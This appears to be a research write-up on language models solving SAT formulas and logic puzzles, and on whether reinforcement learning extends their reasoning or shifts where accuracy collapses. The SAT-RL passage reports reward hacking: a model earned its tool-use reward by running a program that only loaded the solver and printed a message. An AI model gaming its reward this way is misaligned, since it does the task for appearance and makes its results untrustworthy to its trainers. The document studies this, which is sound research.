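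These formulas have a density of only 3, and a random one with 12 variables and 36 clauses has about 33 satisfying assignments on average. The power law probably doesn't extend to much larger formulas near the satisfiability threshold either. A program can solve the logic problems in time proportional to the size of the proof, so a deeper problem needs only proportionally more reasoning. Near the threshold, the time a backtracking search takes grows exponentially with the size of the formula, so training cannot keep the search within a fixed token budget as formulas get larger.

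### Training a model to use a solver

Training can also teach a model to avoid the search. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to write programs that call a solver. They trained it first on worked examples, then with rewards for correct answers and for formulas logically equivalent to the original problem. Its accuracy on the story puzzles of Wei and colleagues rose from 14.1% to 97.2%. The first figure is misleadingly low because, before this training, fewer than a fifth of the model's answers were in a readable format. By 2026, strong models also did well on these puzzles without this training, with Claude Sonnet 5 scoring 93.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 92.0%.

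The reward for an equivalent formula was important. Without it, the model sometimes earned the reward for using the tool by running a program that only loaded the solver and printed a message. Its accuracy without this reward was 91.2%, but only 80.6% of its formulas matched the puzzles, so some of its correct answers came from a wrong translation or from no real use of the solver.

The trained model also improved on a varied set of other puzzles, from 33.9% to 59.9%. But since the solver did the search, these scores don't show that training extended the model's own reasoning.

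### What a moved collapse can show

After reinforcement learning, models still collapse, but on harder problems than before. SATURN's trained 7B model still failed on more than 90% of the formulas with seven variables and 40 three-literal clauses, although such a formula has only 128 possible assignments.

If training shifts the point at which accuracy collapses, that is weak evidence for the training explanation, because the rival explanations also predict a shift. Training that rewards correct answers can make each step more reliable or change how much a model writes. In the SATQuest experiment, the model copies trained on mathematical notation wrote much longer answers as their accuracy improved, until they reached the 8,192-token limit. A model that writes more can search for longer, whether or not the problem resembles those it was trained on.

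How gains spread to other problems is more informative. SATQuest supports the training explanation most clearly, because gains transferred poorly between notations even though the required search stayed the same. SATURN also supports it, because training reduced errors much less on long formulas than on familiar ones. However, both experiments used small models, and o3-mini scored similarly in all four notations, which suggests that broader training can largely remove the dependence on format.

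A cleaner test would train one copy of a model on small formulas and another on large ones, then test both on formulas of every size with the same token budget. If training mainly improves reliability or extends the search, the copy trained on large formulas should also do well on small ones. If each copy does best near the sizes it trained on, even when smaller formulas need less search, then the range of sizes in training is part of what limits performance.
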